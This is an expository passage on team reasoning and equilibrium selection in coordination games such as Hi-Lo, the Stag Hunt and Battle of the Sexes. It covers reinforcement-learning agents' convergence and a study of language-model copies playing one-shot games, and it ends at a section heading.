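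Bacharach hypothesized that a game is more likely to prompt the "us" frame if it has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome. He expected Hi-Lo to prompt the frame in most players and the Prisoner's Dilemma to do so less reliably, because a player in that game may also notice that her partner could double-cross her. The Stag Hunt presumably falls somewhere between. A stag-hunter's partner has no motive to double-cross her, but she still gets nothing if he plays safe and hunts hare. *Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2022) found a correlation of 0.18 between people feeling close to a partner and choosing as a team reasoner would, so the link seems real but weak.

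Sugden thinks people can choose whether to endorse team reasoning, but rationality doesn't require them to. In *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), he makes acting on it conditional on assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the others endorse the same principle and will act on it. This sounds circular, since each player's commitment refers to everyone else's. Gold and Sugden answer by comparing it to a treaty that each country can ratify on its own, but that binds nobody until a certain number have done so. Assurance might come from a public announcement or from long experience of how people behave.

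Sugden's and Bacharach's theories can imply opposite choices. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob will reason as a member of the team, and that otherwise he will choose Hare. Her expected payoff is 2.4 from Stag and 2.6 from Hare. Under Sugden's theory, she has no reason to choose Stag because she lacks assurance that Bob will reason as a team member. Under Bacharach's theory, she should choose Stag because the gain to the pair outweighs her small expected loss.

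Both accounts partly assume the trust they were supposed to explain. Ann has grounds for expecting Bob to choose Hi only because the premises include common knowledge that he identifies with the pair. The schema doesn't explain how Ann knows how Bob sees the game. Bacharach leaves that to psychology, and Sugden leaves it largely to experience.

Still, expecting Bob to team-reason is different from expecting him to choose Hi. Ann and Bob could just as well have come to expect Lo from each other. But if each knows that the other is team-reasoning, they can't both choose Lo, because Lo isn't part of the best plan. Expecting each other to team-reason also helps them coordinate in any other game with a single best plan, including games they have never seen.

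### When a partner may not join in

In Bacharach's theory of unreliable team reasoning, each player identifies with the group independently with probability *w*, rather than with certainty. Players who identify with the group, called members, look for the plan that is best for the pair on average, allowing for the chance that the other player is not following it. Gold and Sugden suppose that members know *w*, because anyone who sees the game as a problem "for us" also gets some sense of how likely others are to see it that way.

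We also have to say what non-members do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is easy, because defecting is better for an individual whatever the partner does. The Stag Hunt has no such action. Suppose that non-members play safe and choose Hare. If the plan for members is Stag, then:

- both players are members with probability *w*², and the average payoff is 4
- exactly one is a member with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and the average is 1.5
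- neither is a member with probability (1 − *w*)², and the average is 2

Adding these up gives an average payoff of 2 − *w* + 3*w*² for the Stag plan. If the plan is Hare, everyone chooses Hare and the average is 2. Stag is the better plan when 3*w*² is greater than *w*, or when *w* is above 1/3. At *w* = 1/4 the Stag plan yields 1.94, slightly less than Hare, and at *w* = 1/2 it yields 2.25. In Aumann's version of the game, where a lone stag-hunter loses much more relative to the possible gain, the same calculation gives a threshold of 3/4.

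The prediction depends heavily on what non-members are assumed to do. If they choose Stag even one time in six, Stag is the best plan in the example game for any *w* above zero. If non-members knew that *w* was above 2/3, they would choose Stag too, because it would be their best reply.

In Hi-Lo, the best plan is Hi for any *w* above zero if non-members toss coins, but only for *w* above 2/3 if they always choose Lo. A team reasoner among habitual Lo-players may therefore have to play Lo, even though both players would do better if both chose Hi.

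### Battle of the Sexes, where two plans tie

The schema requires one joint plan to be better than all others. In a single round of Battle of the Sexes, matching on A and matching on B give the same total payoff of 17, so the schema yields no conclusion. Colman and colleagues call the theory indeterminate in such cases, and Gold and Sugden set the question aside. But a natural extension of the theory is to ask which plans the pair can carry out.

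Suppose first that nothing distinguishes the players or the options, so each player sees only "my favourite" and "my partner's favourite". Any plan must then give both players the same rule. The best such rule, as with superrational players, is for each to pick their own favourite half the time, independently. This gives each player an expected payoff of 4.25, compared with 4.12 in the mixed equilibrium.

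Tossing coins is not an equilibrium. If Bob tosses a coin, Ann gains 0.75 on average by always picking her favourite instead of tossing one too, and Bob loses 0.75. An individual reasoner would do this, but a team reasoner has no reason to, because the pair gains nothing. The two theories predict almost the same share of matches in this game, 50% for team reasoning and 48.4% for the mixed equilibrium. How often players pick their own favourite is a better test, because team reasoning predicts 50% and the mixed equilibrium predicts 59%.

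If the game's description labels the two players player 1 and player 2, a rule based on roles, such as "go to player 1's favourite", is better for the pair, with an average of 8.5. If both see the same list of options, they could also pick the one listed first.

The rule "go to player 1's favourite" is itself tied with "go to player 2's favourite". The pair still needs a focal point, and player 1 is the more obvious one. Gold and Colman point out that salience alone gives a player no reason to choose an option. Team reasoning can supply the reason, because following whatever stands out to both players is a better plan for the pair than choosing at random.

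In repeated play, going to A every time gives the pair the same total payoff as alternating, so a team that cares only about the total has no reason to prefer alternating. Team reasoning gives the players a reason to prefer it only if the team's goal depends on how they share the gains.

### Mutual advantage as the team's goal

*Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games* (Karpus and Radzvilas, 2017) proposes such a goal. It starts from a problem with adding players' payoffs together. In standard theory, payoffs only represent a player's preferences, and tripled payoffs represent the same preferences equally well. If we triple the row player's payoffs in Battle of the Sexes, the totals become 37 for A and 31 for B, so the tie disappears even though nobody's preferences have changed.

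Their measure asks how far each player gets from a reference point towards their favourite outcome:

individual advantage = (payoff − reference point) ÷ (highest payoff − reference point)

The mutual advantage of an outcome is the smaller of the two players' individual advantages. The team tries to maximize this, provided that neither player gets less than they could guarantee themselves alone. Karpus and Radzvilas consider several reference points for measuring individual advantage. In their examples, they use the worst payoff a player could get when everyone plays a best reply to some belief, which is 0 in all three games here.

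In Hi-Lo, joint Hi scores 100% and joint Lo 50%. In the Stag Hunt, joint Stag scores 100% and joint Hare 50%. In Battle of the Sexes, a match on A gives the row player their favourite outcome but takes the column player only 70% of the way to theirs, so it scores 70%. A match on B also scores 70%, and multiplying either player's payoffs doesn't change the scores, so the two matches tie in a single round. Karpus and Radzvilas discuss one-shot games, but if we apply their measure to average payoffs over an even number of rounds, alternation scores 85% and always choosing A scores 70%. Under the theory, the players should then alternate, although they still have to settle whose turn comes first.

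Whether the team's plan is an equilibrium can also depend on the team's goal. In one version of the game of Chicken, the two equilibria without randomising give 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and a compromise gives 4 to each. The two equilibria tie for the highest total payoff, but the compromise is best for mutual advantage if we leave out randomised plans. The compromise is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain by abandoning it.

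Sugden has moved further from maximising. In *Team Reasoning and Intentional Cooperation for Mutual Benefit* (2014), team members pursue common interests without maximising a common payoff. According to Gold and Colman, his later theory accepts a convention as long as everyone does better under it than they could guarantee alone. Joint Lo passes this test because it pays 1, which is more than a player can guarantee alone. Joint Hare fails it in the example Stag Hunt because a player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the partner does. This version of team reasoning therefore permits the worse equilibrium in Hi-Lo, the easier of the two games.

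| Version of team reasoning | Hi-Lo | Battle of the Sexes, one round | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge that both identify; goal is the average payoff | Hi | Matches tie; without labels, own favourite half the time | Stag |
| Unreliable, non-members choose Lo or Hare | Hi if *w* is above 2/3, otherwise Lo | No unique plan | Stag if *w* is above 1/3, otherwise Hare |
| Unreliable, non-members toss coins | Hi | No unique plan | Stag |
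| Mutual advantage (Karpus and Radzvilas) | Hi | Matches tie at 70% | Stag |
| Sugden's later standard | Hi or Lo | A or B | Stag |

### Accounts that do without a team

Other theories predict Hi and Stag without treating the pair as an agent. Gold and Colman discuss social projection, the psychological theory that people expect others to choose as they do. If Ann expects Bob to choose as she does, she expects 2 from Hi and 1 from Lo. This is close to superrational reasoning and is open to the same objection, that Ann's choice doesn't cause Bob's. Gold and Colman also discuss virtual bargaining, in which players do what they would have agreed to do if they could have talked. They object that no bargaining has taken place, so neither player has an agreement to keep.

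Guala (2018), in *Coordination, team reasoning, and solution thinking*, develops the philosopher Adam Morton's idea of solution thinking, in which a player looks for the outcome that would solve the shared problem and works back to the action it requires, assuming the partner will do the same. Guala argues that common beliefs result from coordination, and that players don't need them to start. He doesn't reject team reasoning, since he thinks that people who reason as a team are using a special type of simulation. Pacherie, in *Solution Thinking and Team Reasoning*, asks how different the two approaches are.

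Team reasoning and projection predict nearly the same choices in Hi-Lo, but they differ on what would change a player's mind. If Ann is projecting her own choice onto Bob, evidence that he is a very different sort of person should make her less confident in her choice. If she is team-reasoning, that evidence should matter only if it suggests that he doesn't see the two of them as a group or that he would judge the best plan differently.

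### What would count in an artificial agent

Team reasoning is a theory of how an agent gets from payoffs to a choice, so choosing Hi doesn't by itself show that a program uses it. The program would count as a team reasoner if it compared joint plans by their value to the group and then did its part in the best one, even if it had no feeling of belonging. In *Simulation of Group Agency*, Noichl and Marx build this procedure into simulated agents and compare their performance with that of classically rational agents. Nobody wrote the procedure that a trained system such as a language model follows, so we have to infer it from what the system does in different conditions.

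One way to test for team reasoning is to change the program's partner. In the Stag Hunt, a team reasoner should switch to Hare when it learns that its partner is unlikely to be a team member and that non-members choose Hare. A program that chooses Stag regardless may only be attracted to the payoff of 4. Another test is to let a program see many pairs settle on Hare, the worse outcome, and then give it a partner that it knows to be a team reasoner. It will choose Hare again if it goes by past behaviour, but Stag if it team-reasons.

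Bacharach assumes that the players identify with the group independently, which may not hold for copies of one program. If two copies always either both team-reason or both fail to, neither ever hunts stag alone. The Stag plan then yields 4*w* + 2(1 − *w*), which is more than 2 for any *w* above zero. So Stag should be an easier choice for a team reasoner facing its own copy than for one facing a stranger, unless randomness in the copies' answers removes this correlation.

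Training agents on a shared reward differs from team reasoning, although the two sound similar. Each agent receives the same reward, such as the average of the two payoffs, and learns to increase it. This changes the payoffs, but each agent still adjusts its own actions to whatever its partner currently does. In the Stag Hunt, averaging produces the table above, and if both agents start out choosing Stag less than one time in six, each will find that Hare earns more. In Hi-Lo, averaging has no effect. In Battle of the Sexes, both matches become worth 8.5 to each agent, which removes the conflict but gives them no way to choose between A and B.

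Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, compare team reasoners with "benefactors", who adopt the team's payoffs but decide as individuals. They show that any equilibrium of unreliable team reasoning is also an equilibrium among benefactors, but the converse is false, so benefactors can settle on equilibria that team reasoners would avoid. In the example Stag Hunt, with non-members choosing Hare, benefactors can settle on Stag whenever *w* is at least 1/6 and on Hare at any *w*. Between 1/6 and 1/3 they may choose Stag when the pair would do better with Hare, and above 1/3 they may choose Hare when the pair would do better with Stag.

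A developer could instead use a training method that searches over joint actions and gives each agent its part of the best one. The comparison that defines team reasoning would then happen during training. If an agent learned to press the Hi button this way and could not see the payoffs, it would keep pressing Hi after someone swapped them.

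## Which equilibrium reinforcement-learning agents reach

The simplest reinforcement-learning agents have no model of their partner. Each agent estimates the reward from each of its own actions, moves that estimate a little towards each new reward, and comes to favour the action with the highest estimate. Which equilibrium two such agents reach therefore depends heavily on early training, when both are still exploring by trying actions more or less at random.

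### Why the safer action looks better

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied two kinds of learner. Independent learners ignore the other agent. Joint-action learners estimate a value for every pair of actions and also try to learn how the partner behaves. One of their games is the penalty game, in which both players always get the same payoff. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses this version, where *k* is zero or negative:

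| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | *k* | 0 | 10 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Right** | 10 | 0 | *k* |

The players do best if one chooses Left and the other Right. Both choosing Middle is also an equilibrium, because if only one player switches, that player's payoff drops from 2 to 0.

Suppose *k* is −30 and two independent learners start by choosing each action a third of the time.

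1. Left earns −30, 0 and 10 equally often, an average of −6.67. Right has the same average. Middle earns 0, 2 and 0, an average of 0.67.
2. Both agents start to favour Middle. Once each chooses it 80% of the time and the other actions 10% each, Left and Right average −2 and Middle averages 1.6.
3. As exploration dies out, Left and Right are worth 0 and Middle is worth 2. Both agents stay at Middle and earn 2 a round instead of 10.

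The agents did reach the better outcome, and received 10 in two of every nine early rounds. But an independent learner stores only one value for Left, which averages the 10s with the −30s. Researchers call this problem *relative overgeneralisation*. The agent judges an action by how well it does against everything an exploring partner tries, when it should judge it by how well it does against the right reply.

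With a partner choosing at random, Middle has the highest average payoff whenever *k* is below −8. The benchmark used values of 0, −25, −50, −75 and −100, so four of its five settings push a learner towards Middle from the start. An exploring partner tries Left about as often as Right, but a little asymmetry between them would be enough to reverse the preference for Middle. For example, if the partner never chose Left and chose Right more than one time in six, Left would be the better reply even with *k* at −30.

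Learning the values of joint actions doesn't solve the problem by itself. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learner can record that Left and Right together yield 10, but it still has to choose its own action. If it does so by weighting each payoff by how often the partner has chosen the corresponding action, its estimate for Left is again −6.67.

Their other well-known test, the climbing game, shows how agents can improve step by step and still get stuck. These are the payoffs in *QSIM* (2026), which presents a method for correcting overestimated action values:

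| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The row player's best action against a random partner is A, and the column player's is C, so the pair starts at a payoff of 5. The column player can then gain by switching to B, which pays 6, and the row player can gain by also switching to B, which pays 7. The pair stops at 7 because the best outcome, 11, requires the row player to choose C and the column player to choose A, and whichever player switches first causes a penalty of 30.

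Exploration can stop the climb even earlier. The column player gains by moving to B only if the row player strays to B and to C less than 4% of the time each, because one of those strays loses 30 points. The row player gains by moving to B only if strays are below 2.7%. Agents that keep exploring more than this stay at payoffs of 5 or 6, which are not equilibrium payoffs in this game.

Neural networks can have the same difficulty when they estimate the payoffs of joint actions. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared several network designs on a penalty game, and all of them misestimated the payoffs of the two best joint actions. According to the paper, this is probably because the individual actions involved lead to a penalty in far more combinations than they lead to the high reward, so a network that fits most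 of the payoff table well gets the entries for the best joint actions wrong.

### Why Hi-Lo is easier than the Stag Hunt

The same arithmetic applies to the example games. This table gives the average reward from each action as the partner's behaviour changes:

| Partner's chance of choosing Hi or Stag | Hi | Lo | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
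| 90% | 1.8 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

In the Hi-Lo game, Hi has a higher expected payoff than Lo when the partner explores both actions equally. Both agents shift towards Hi, which raises its expected payoff further. In the Stag Hunt, Hare has the higher expected payoff at first, so both agents shift towards it and the expected payoff of Stag falls sharply.

In Hi-Lo, a mismatch gives an agent a payoff of 0 whichever action it chose, so Hi still has the higher average payoff against a partner who chooses at random. Independent learners can still end up at Lo, but only if each starts out choosing Hi less than a third of the time. To reach Stag in the Stag Hunt, they must each start out choosing Stag more than two-thirds of the time. Success in Hi-Lo is therefore weak evidence that a learning method can find good equilibria in general.

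### Rare mistakes and the long run

Starting points should matter less if the agents keep making occasional mistakes, because a run of mistakes can move them from one equilibrium to another. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) worked out which equilibrium a population spends most of its time in when its members usually choose the best reply to what the population is doing but occasionally choose at random.

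If 30 hunters playing the example Stag Hunt all hunt hare, about 20 must switch to Stag by mistake before Stag becomes the best reply. If they all hunt stag, about 10 mistakes are enough to make Hare the best reply. If each hunter has a 1% chance of making a mistake, 10 simultaneous mistakes are about 10²⁰ times as likely as 20. The population therefore leaves Stag far more easily than it leaves Hare, so in the long run it is almost always at Hare. In Hi-Lo, by contrast, 10 mistakes take the population from Lo to Hi, and 20 are needed to bring it back.

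An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as the probability of mistakes approaches zero. In symmetric games with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the stochastically stable one. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached the same conclusion for a model where players respond to a sample of recent play and mistakes accumulate in the record. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, and lists this as one of the points on which reinforcement learning and game theory differ.

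The theorem's long-run prediction can take a very long time to come true. In the example, a population that starts at Stag has less than one chance in a trillion of leaving it in any given round. No training run lasts long enough to make leaving likely, so for a large population the starting point may be a better predictor of the outcome than the theorem. Smaller groups that make mistakes more often could reach the predicted equilibrium during training.

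The classical result also assumes that agents care only about average payoffs. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* replaces the average with

value = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × payoff)).

When β is close to zero, this is roughly the average payoff plus β/2 times the variance. A positive β therefore gives extra weight to good outcomes, which makes the agent risk-seeking, and a negative β makes it risk-averse. Applying the formula to the example games gives these values:

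| β | Stag against a coin-tosser | Hare against a coin-tosser | Chance of Stag needed to choose Stag | Chance of Hi needed to choose Hi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.13 | 2.44 | 88% | 38% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.28 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 2.87 | 2.56 | 37% | 27% |
| 1 | 3.33 | 2.62 | 16% | 21% |

The long-run outcome switches when the required chance crosses one half, which happens in the Stag Hunt at a β of about 0.28. Populations with a higher β settle on joint Stag, while those with a lower β settle on joint Hare. Joint Hare is the *maximin* equilibrium, in which each player chooses the action with the higher minimum payoff (2 for Hare and 0 for Stag). The 0.28 threshold is specific to these payoffs, and doubling them all would halve it.

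In Hi-Lo the required chance is 1/(e^β + 2), which stays below one half however risk-averse the agents are. Hi has the higher payoff, and its worst case is no worse than Lo's, so no attitude to risk favours Lo. The paper proves that an equilibrium with both properties is stochastically stable at every β. This also holds when mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, and when the two players come from populations with different attitudes to risk.

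### Algorithms that tilt the choice

Engineers had been changing how agents weigh good and bad results long before this theorem. In distributed Q-learning, an early optimistic method, each agent remembers the best result an action has produced and ignores worse ones. In the example Stag Hunt, Stag's best result is 4 and Hare's is 3, so the agent chooses Stag. This method is the limit of the formula above as β goes to infinity. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) notes that it is guaranteed to reach the team's best outcome if rewards and transitions are deterministic. With random rewards, an agent can mistake luck for coordination. It will rank an action that yields 100 once in a thousand tries and nothing otherwise above one that always yields 4.

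Later methods were less extreme. *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2007), uses a fast learning rate, *g*, when a reward is better than expected and a slow one, *s*, when it is worse. Against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin, the estimates settle where the upward and downward adjustments balance, at 4*g*/(*g* + *s*) for Stag and (3*g* + 2*s*)/(*g* + *s*) for Hare. Stag has the higher value if *g* is more than twice *s*. Lenient learning ignores many low rewards early in training, when they mostly reflect a partner's exploration, and fewer later.

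*Pareto Actor-Critic*, by Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), has each agent value an action during training as if the others will respond with whatever makes the joint outcome best. An agent therefore values Stag at 4 and Hare at 3, whatever its partner is actually doing. The method is for games in which all players agree on the best outcome. In Battle of the Sexes, where they disagree, each agent would assume that the other was about to give way.

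Standard methods still need this kind of help. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) cites Christianos and colleagues' finding that two widely used algorithms consistently converged to suboptimal outcomes on the same set of tasks. The paper itself addresses a narrower problem, which is that unlucky samples can push an agent towards a worse outcome even when its expected update points towards the best one. In most of the original games, the expected update initially points away from the best outcome, so the paper makes the games easier. It cuts the penalty for failed cooperation from 0.1 to 0.015 in a food-gathering task and from 0.1 to 0.02 in a boulder-pushing task, and alters the payoffs of the climbing and penalty games. Good results on the altered games show that the sampling is more reliable, but not that the method overcomes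 relative overgeneralisation, which the changes were meant to remove.

Almost three decades after Claus and Boutilier's paper, the three-by-three climbing game is still hard enough that researchers also use it to test methods with other aims. *QSIM* uses it to measure how quickly algorithms converge and whether they escape local optima. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which makes one agent's policy depend on another's, uses it alongside the penalty game and a simpler coordination game.

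### Three Stag Hunts where neither equilibrium is risk-dominant

Several recent experiments report learners that reach joint Stag. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, varied the learners' risk aversion. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, compared an evolutionary method with several alternatives. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, gave some learners human-like attitudes to gains and losses. Their payoffs differ from the example game in an important way:

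| Game | Both Stag | Stag alone | Hare alone | Both Hare | Chance of Stag needed to choose Stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Gonzales and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Shi and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Waldner and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

In all three experiments, Stag and Hare earn the same expected payoff against a partner who chooses each with equal probability, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. A learner that reaches Stag therefore has not overcome risk dominance, and a small bias in the method or the starting point could be enough to lead it there.

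With the payoffs Gonzales and colleagues use, joint Hare is the maximin equilibrium but not the risk-dominant one, although they call it risk-dominant. Their agents move around a nine-by-nine grid, collect resources and then meet to receive the payoffs. The algorithm estimates values for joint actions and computes an equilibrium at each step, with an adjustable parameter for risk aversion. The most risk-averse pairs settled on Hare, with a total return near 20, and the least risk-averse settled on Stag, with a return near 60. Risk-neutral pairs and pairs that computed an ordinary Nash equilibrium also reached Stag, with somewhat lower returns.

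This agrees with the theory about which way risk aversion pushes, and a tied game shows it clearly because nothing else favours either equilibrium. But the size of the returns depends on more than which equilibrium the agents choose. When they meet, two stag-hunters get a total of 8 and two hare-hunters get 4, a ratio of two to one, while the returns differ by three to one. The stag-hunting pairs must also have met more often or wasted fewer meetings.

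The researchers then had the partner sometimes take a fixed action instead of following its policy. Robustness here means the share of its original return that a pair keeps. Hare-hunters were very robust, keeping most of their return, while stag-hunters lost much of theirs. However, a stag-hunting pair could lose up to two-thirds of its return and still earn as much as a hare-hunting pair that lost nothing.

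Shi and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which makes many slightly altered copies of a policy, scores them against opponents, and moves the policy towards the copies that scored best. They added a control layer that also scores each copy against a stable reference opponent. In all 30 runs, both players ended with at least a 90% chance of choosing Stag. The same happened in all 30 runs without the control layer and all 30 runs of an ordinary deep-learning method, so the result can't be attributed to the control layer.

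Other methods split between the two equilibria. About 18 of 30 runs of optimistic gradient descent ended at Stag, as did about 14 runs of fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the partner's past choices. A tied game should produce splits near one half when small accidents decide the outcome. A method that builds up a pool of best replies reached Stag in only about 7 runs. Shi and colleagues suspect that this Stag Hunt suited the deep-learning method, because that method did much worse in Battle of the Sexes.

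Waldner and colleagues compared ordinary learners, which maximise average reward, with learners that follow prospect theory. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of risky choice, people judge outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses about 2.25 times as much as gains. When the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, two ordinary learners settled on Hare. Most pairs that included a prospect-theory learner settled on Stag, although one way of setting the reference point led to Hare or to a mixture. When the agents could remember the previous two rounds, pairs of ordinary learners chose each action about half the time.

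The prospect-theory calculation changed at most about 0.4% of the choices in the Stag Hunt without memory, so the experiment does not establish that loss aversion helps agents hunt stag. The prospect-theory learners also stored values for joint actions and kept a belief about the partner, while the ordinary learners stored values only for their own actions. In Claus and Boutilier's terms, the experiment compared joint-action learners with independent learners, and this difference may explain more of the result than loss aversion does.

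A sharper test would start every pair from even odds and use either the example payoffs, where the required chance is 2/3, or Aumann's, where it is 7/8. If a method still reached Stag, averaging and ordinary noise could not explain the result.

### Battle of the Sexes and taking turns

Battle of the Sexes tests whether learners match and who gets the larger payoff. Shi and colleagues set one of the two matches as the target in their version. Their evolution strategy reached it almost every time. Optimistic gradient descent reached it in about 60% of runs, but the remaining runs may have ended at the other match, which would be equally good coordination. LOLA, a method that takes account of how the opponent is learning, clearly failed to coordinate, as its two players ended up choosing different actions in every run.

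Waldner and colleagues also studied an agent that knows the payoffs and doesn't learn. It picks the action that would give it the highest payoff if its partner made the best reply. In the Stag Hunt, it therefore picks Stag. In Battle of the Sexes, two such agents fail to coordinate, because each chooses its own favourite and expects the other to give way, and they earn nothing round after round. Against a learner, the same agent gets its favourite outcome, because the learner discovers that giving way earns something and insisting earns nothing.

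With a memory of two rounds, some pairs of learners chose each option about half the time. They could have been taking turns perfectly, which would give each player an average of 2.5 a round with this study's payoffs of 3 and 2, or choosing independently at random, which would give each an average of 1.25. The overall frequency of each action can't distinguish these cases, so we need to measure the order of actions across rounds.

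Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, propose several scores for how well agents take turns. In their game, which is related to Battle of the Sexes, agents race for a single prize. With two agents, whoever arrives alone gets 100, and both get nothing if they arrive together. The best arrangement is to take turns. They calculate their main score from every pair of consecutive rounds. With two agents, a pair scores 1 if each agent wins once, 0.25 if the same agent wins both, about 0.22 if one round is a tie, and 0 if both are ties.

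Perfect alternation therefore scores 1 and a permanent monopoly scores 0.25. Agents that moved at random scored 0.486. Trained Q-learners, which could see who won the previous round, scored 0.322, which is closer to a monopoly than random play. Their score rose early in training and fell as exploration died out.

The usual measures of fairness don't show how well agents alternate. One common measure divides the smaller number of wins by the larger. If one agent wins 500 rounds in a row and the other wins the next 500, that ratio is 1, the highest possible, but the alternation score is only just above 0.25. Random play, which involves no coordination, scored 0.972 on the same ratio.

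Papadopoulos and colleagues give several reasons for the failure. Giving way lowers an agent's reward now and raises it only in a later round, the partner keeps changing as it learns, and the agents can't signal whose turn it is. Another reason applies to the half of their experiments in which agents saw only their positions. Every round starts from the same positions, so two agents with fixed, non-random policies will produce the same winner each time. Papadopoulos and colleagues maintain that such agents could represent turn-taking, but the agents would have to change their policies between rounds to do it.

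The result may not carry over exactly to Battle of the Sexes. In the race, an agent that always loses gets nothing whether it yields or competes. In the example Battle of the Sexes, an agent's payoff falls from 7 to 0 if it stops giving way. If anything, that should make a lopsided arrangement harder to leave.

Changing agents' rewards can help them coordinate. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2019), in *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners*, studied the Battle of the Exes, in which players want to go to different places but both prefer the same one. If each player makes a single choice, this is Battle of the Sexes with one player's options relabelled. Agents coordinated sooner when their rewards were reduced whenever the other agent got more, a change closer to envy than to what economists usually call loss aversion. In a version where agents could watch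 each other move and change their minds, the reduction also led them to coordinate in some cases where they otherwise had not. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this game did not consistently compare learners with random play, so it is hard to know how much of the reported coordination exceeded chance.

### What learned values reveal about the two theories

Nash equilibrium describes where these agents can settle, since an agent that is still improving its own payoff has not finished learning. However, Garrido-Merchán discusses impossibility results showing that learning rules that ignore the other players' payoffs are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. When agents do settle, which equilibrium they reach depends on their starting points, exploration, noise and attitude to risk, which are not part of the definition of Nash equilibrium.

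Reaching Hi or Stag is not evidence of team reasoning either. An independent learner never compares joint plans, and one that chooses Stag after a lucky start would have chosen Hare with worse luck. This is still true when the agents share a reward. *Pareto Actor-Critic* comes closest to team reasoning, but its agents aim for the best joint outcome because that rule is built into the algorithm, not because they learned it.

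The two accounts make opposite predictions about what happens if a lone hare-hunter's payoff in the example Stag Hunt rises from 3 to 3.5. An independent learner now needs its partner to choose Stag 80% of the time, up from 67%, so Stag should become rarer. A team reasoner whose partner might not identify with the team, and would then choose Hare, has more reason to choose Stag, because a failed attempt leaves the pair with an average of 1.75 instead of 1.5. It needs only a one-in-five chance that its partner identifies with the team, down from one in three.

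## One-shot games between copies of a language model

A language model can read the payoffs in its prompt and choose immediately, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover them by playing. A single round therefore shows which outcome the model aims for before it has learned anything about its partner. Two copies of a model have the same training and presumably the same tendencies, but their answers can still differ because models usually generate text partly at random and the copies may have different roles in the game.

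### Thirteen models told that they face a copy

Sinishaw and colleagues ran about 53,000 plays, including some team games. They tested two company-hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two-player games were of seven kinds and gave each player two to ten actions (at most five in Battle of the Sexes). The researchers showed each copy the payoff table, told it that its counterpart was running the same model, and instructed it to maximise its own reward. The copy then gave a probability for every action, so it could randomise. The researchers calculated the pair's expected joint payoff from the two answers.

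Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels, but they don't say whether both copies saw the same rotation. If both saw the same one, copies with a habit of picking the first option would still match every time, and the rotation would only change which action they matched on. Rotation guards against this habit only if the two copies see different rotations.

### What the score measures

The score compares the pair's joint payoff with a baseline, which is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium. When the pair does better than the baseline,

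score = (joint payoff − baseline) ÷ (best joint payoff − baseline).

When it does worse than the baseline, the score is minus the shortfall divided by the distance from the baseline to the worst joint payoff. A score of 1 is the best possible result, 0 is the baseline, and −1 is the worst possible result.

In the example Hi-Lo game, the baseline is the mixed equilibrium's joint payoff of 4/3. Joint Hi pays 4 in total and joint Lo pays 2, so a pair that always chooses Lo scores (2 − 4/3) ÷ (4 − 4/3) = 0.25. Two players who each report a 50% chance of Hi have an expected joint payoff of 1.5 and score about 0.06. The same calculation for all three example games, with payoffs of 10 and 7 for a match in Battle of the Sexes, gives:

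| What the pair does | Hi-Lo | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the best joint payoff | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always chooses Lo, or Hare | 0.25 | — | 0 |
| Each reports 50% for either action | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Plays the mixed equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Never matches | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A positive score in Hi-Lo doesn't show that a pair has found the payoff-dominant equilibrium, since pairs that habitually play Lo or choose by coin toss also score above zero. Calling a positive score "beating Nash" is also misleading in Hi-Lo, because a pair can score 1 by playing the better Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so a pair can score above zero only by playing something other than that equilibrium.

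High scores are more informative. A pair can score above 0.25 in Hi-Lo only if the players sometimes choose Hi together, and a score of 0.86 requires them to do so at least 81% of the time. In the Stag Hunt, the baseline is both players choosing Hare, so any positive score requires them to sometimes choose Stag together.

### Results by game

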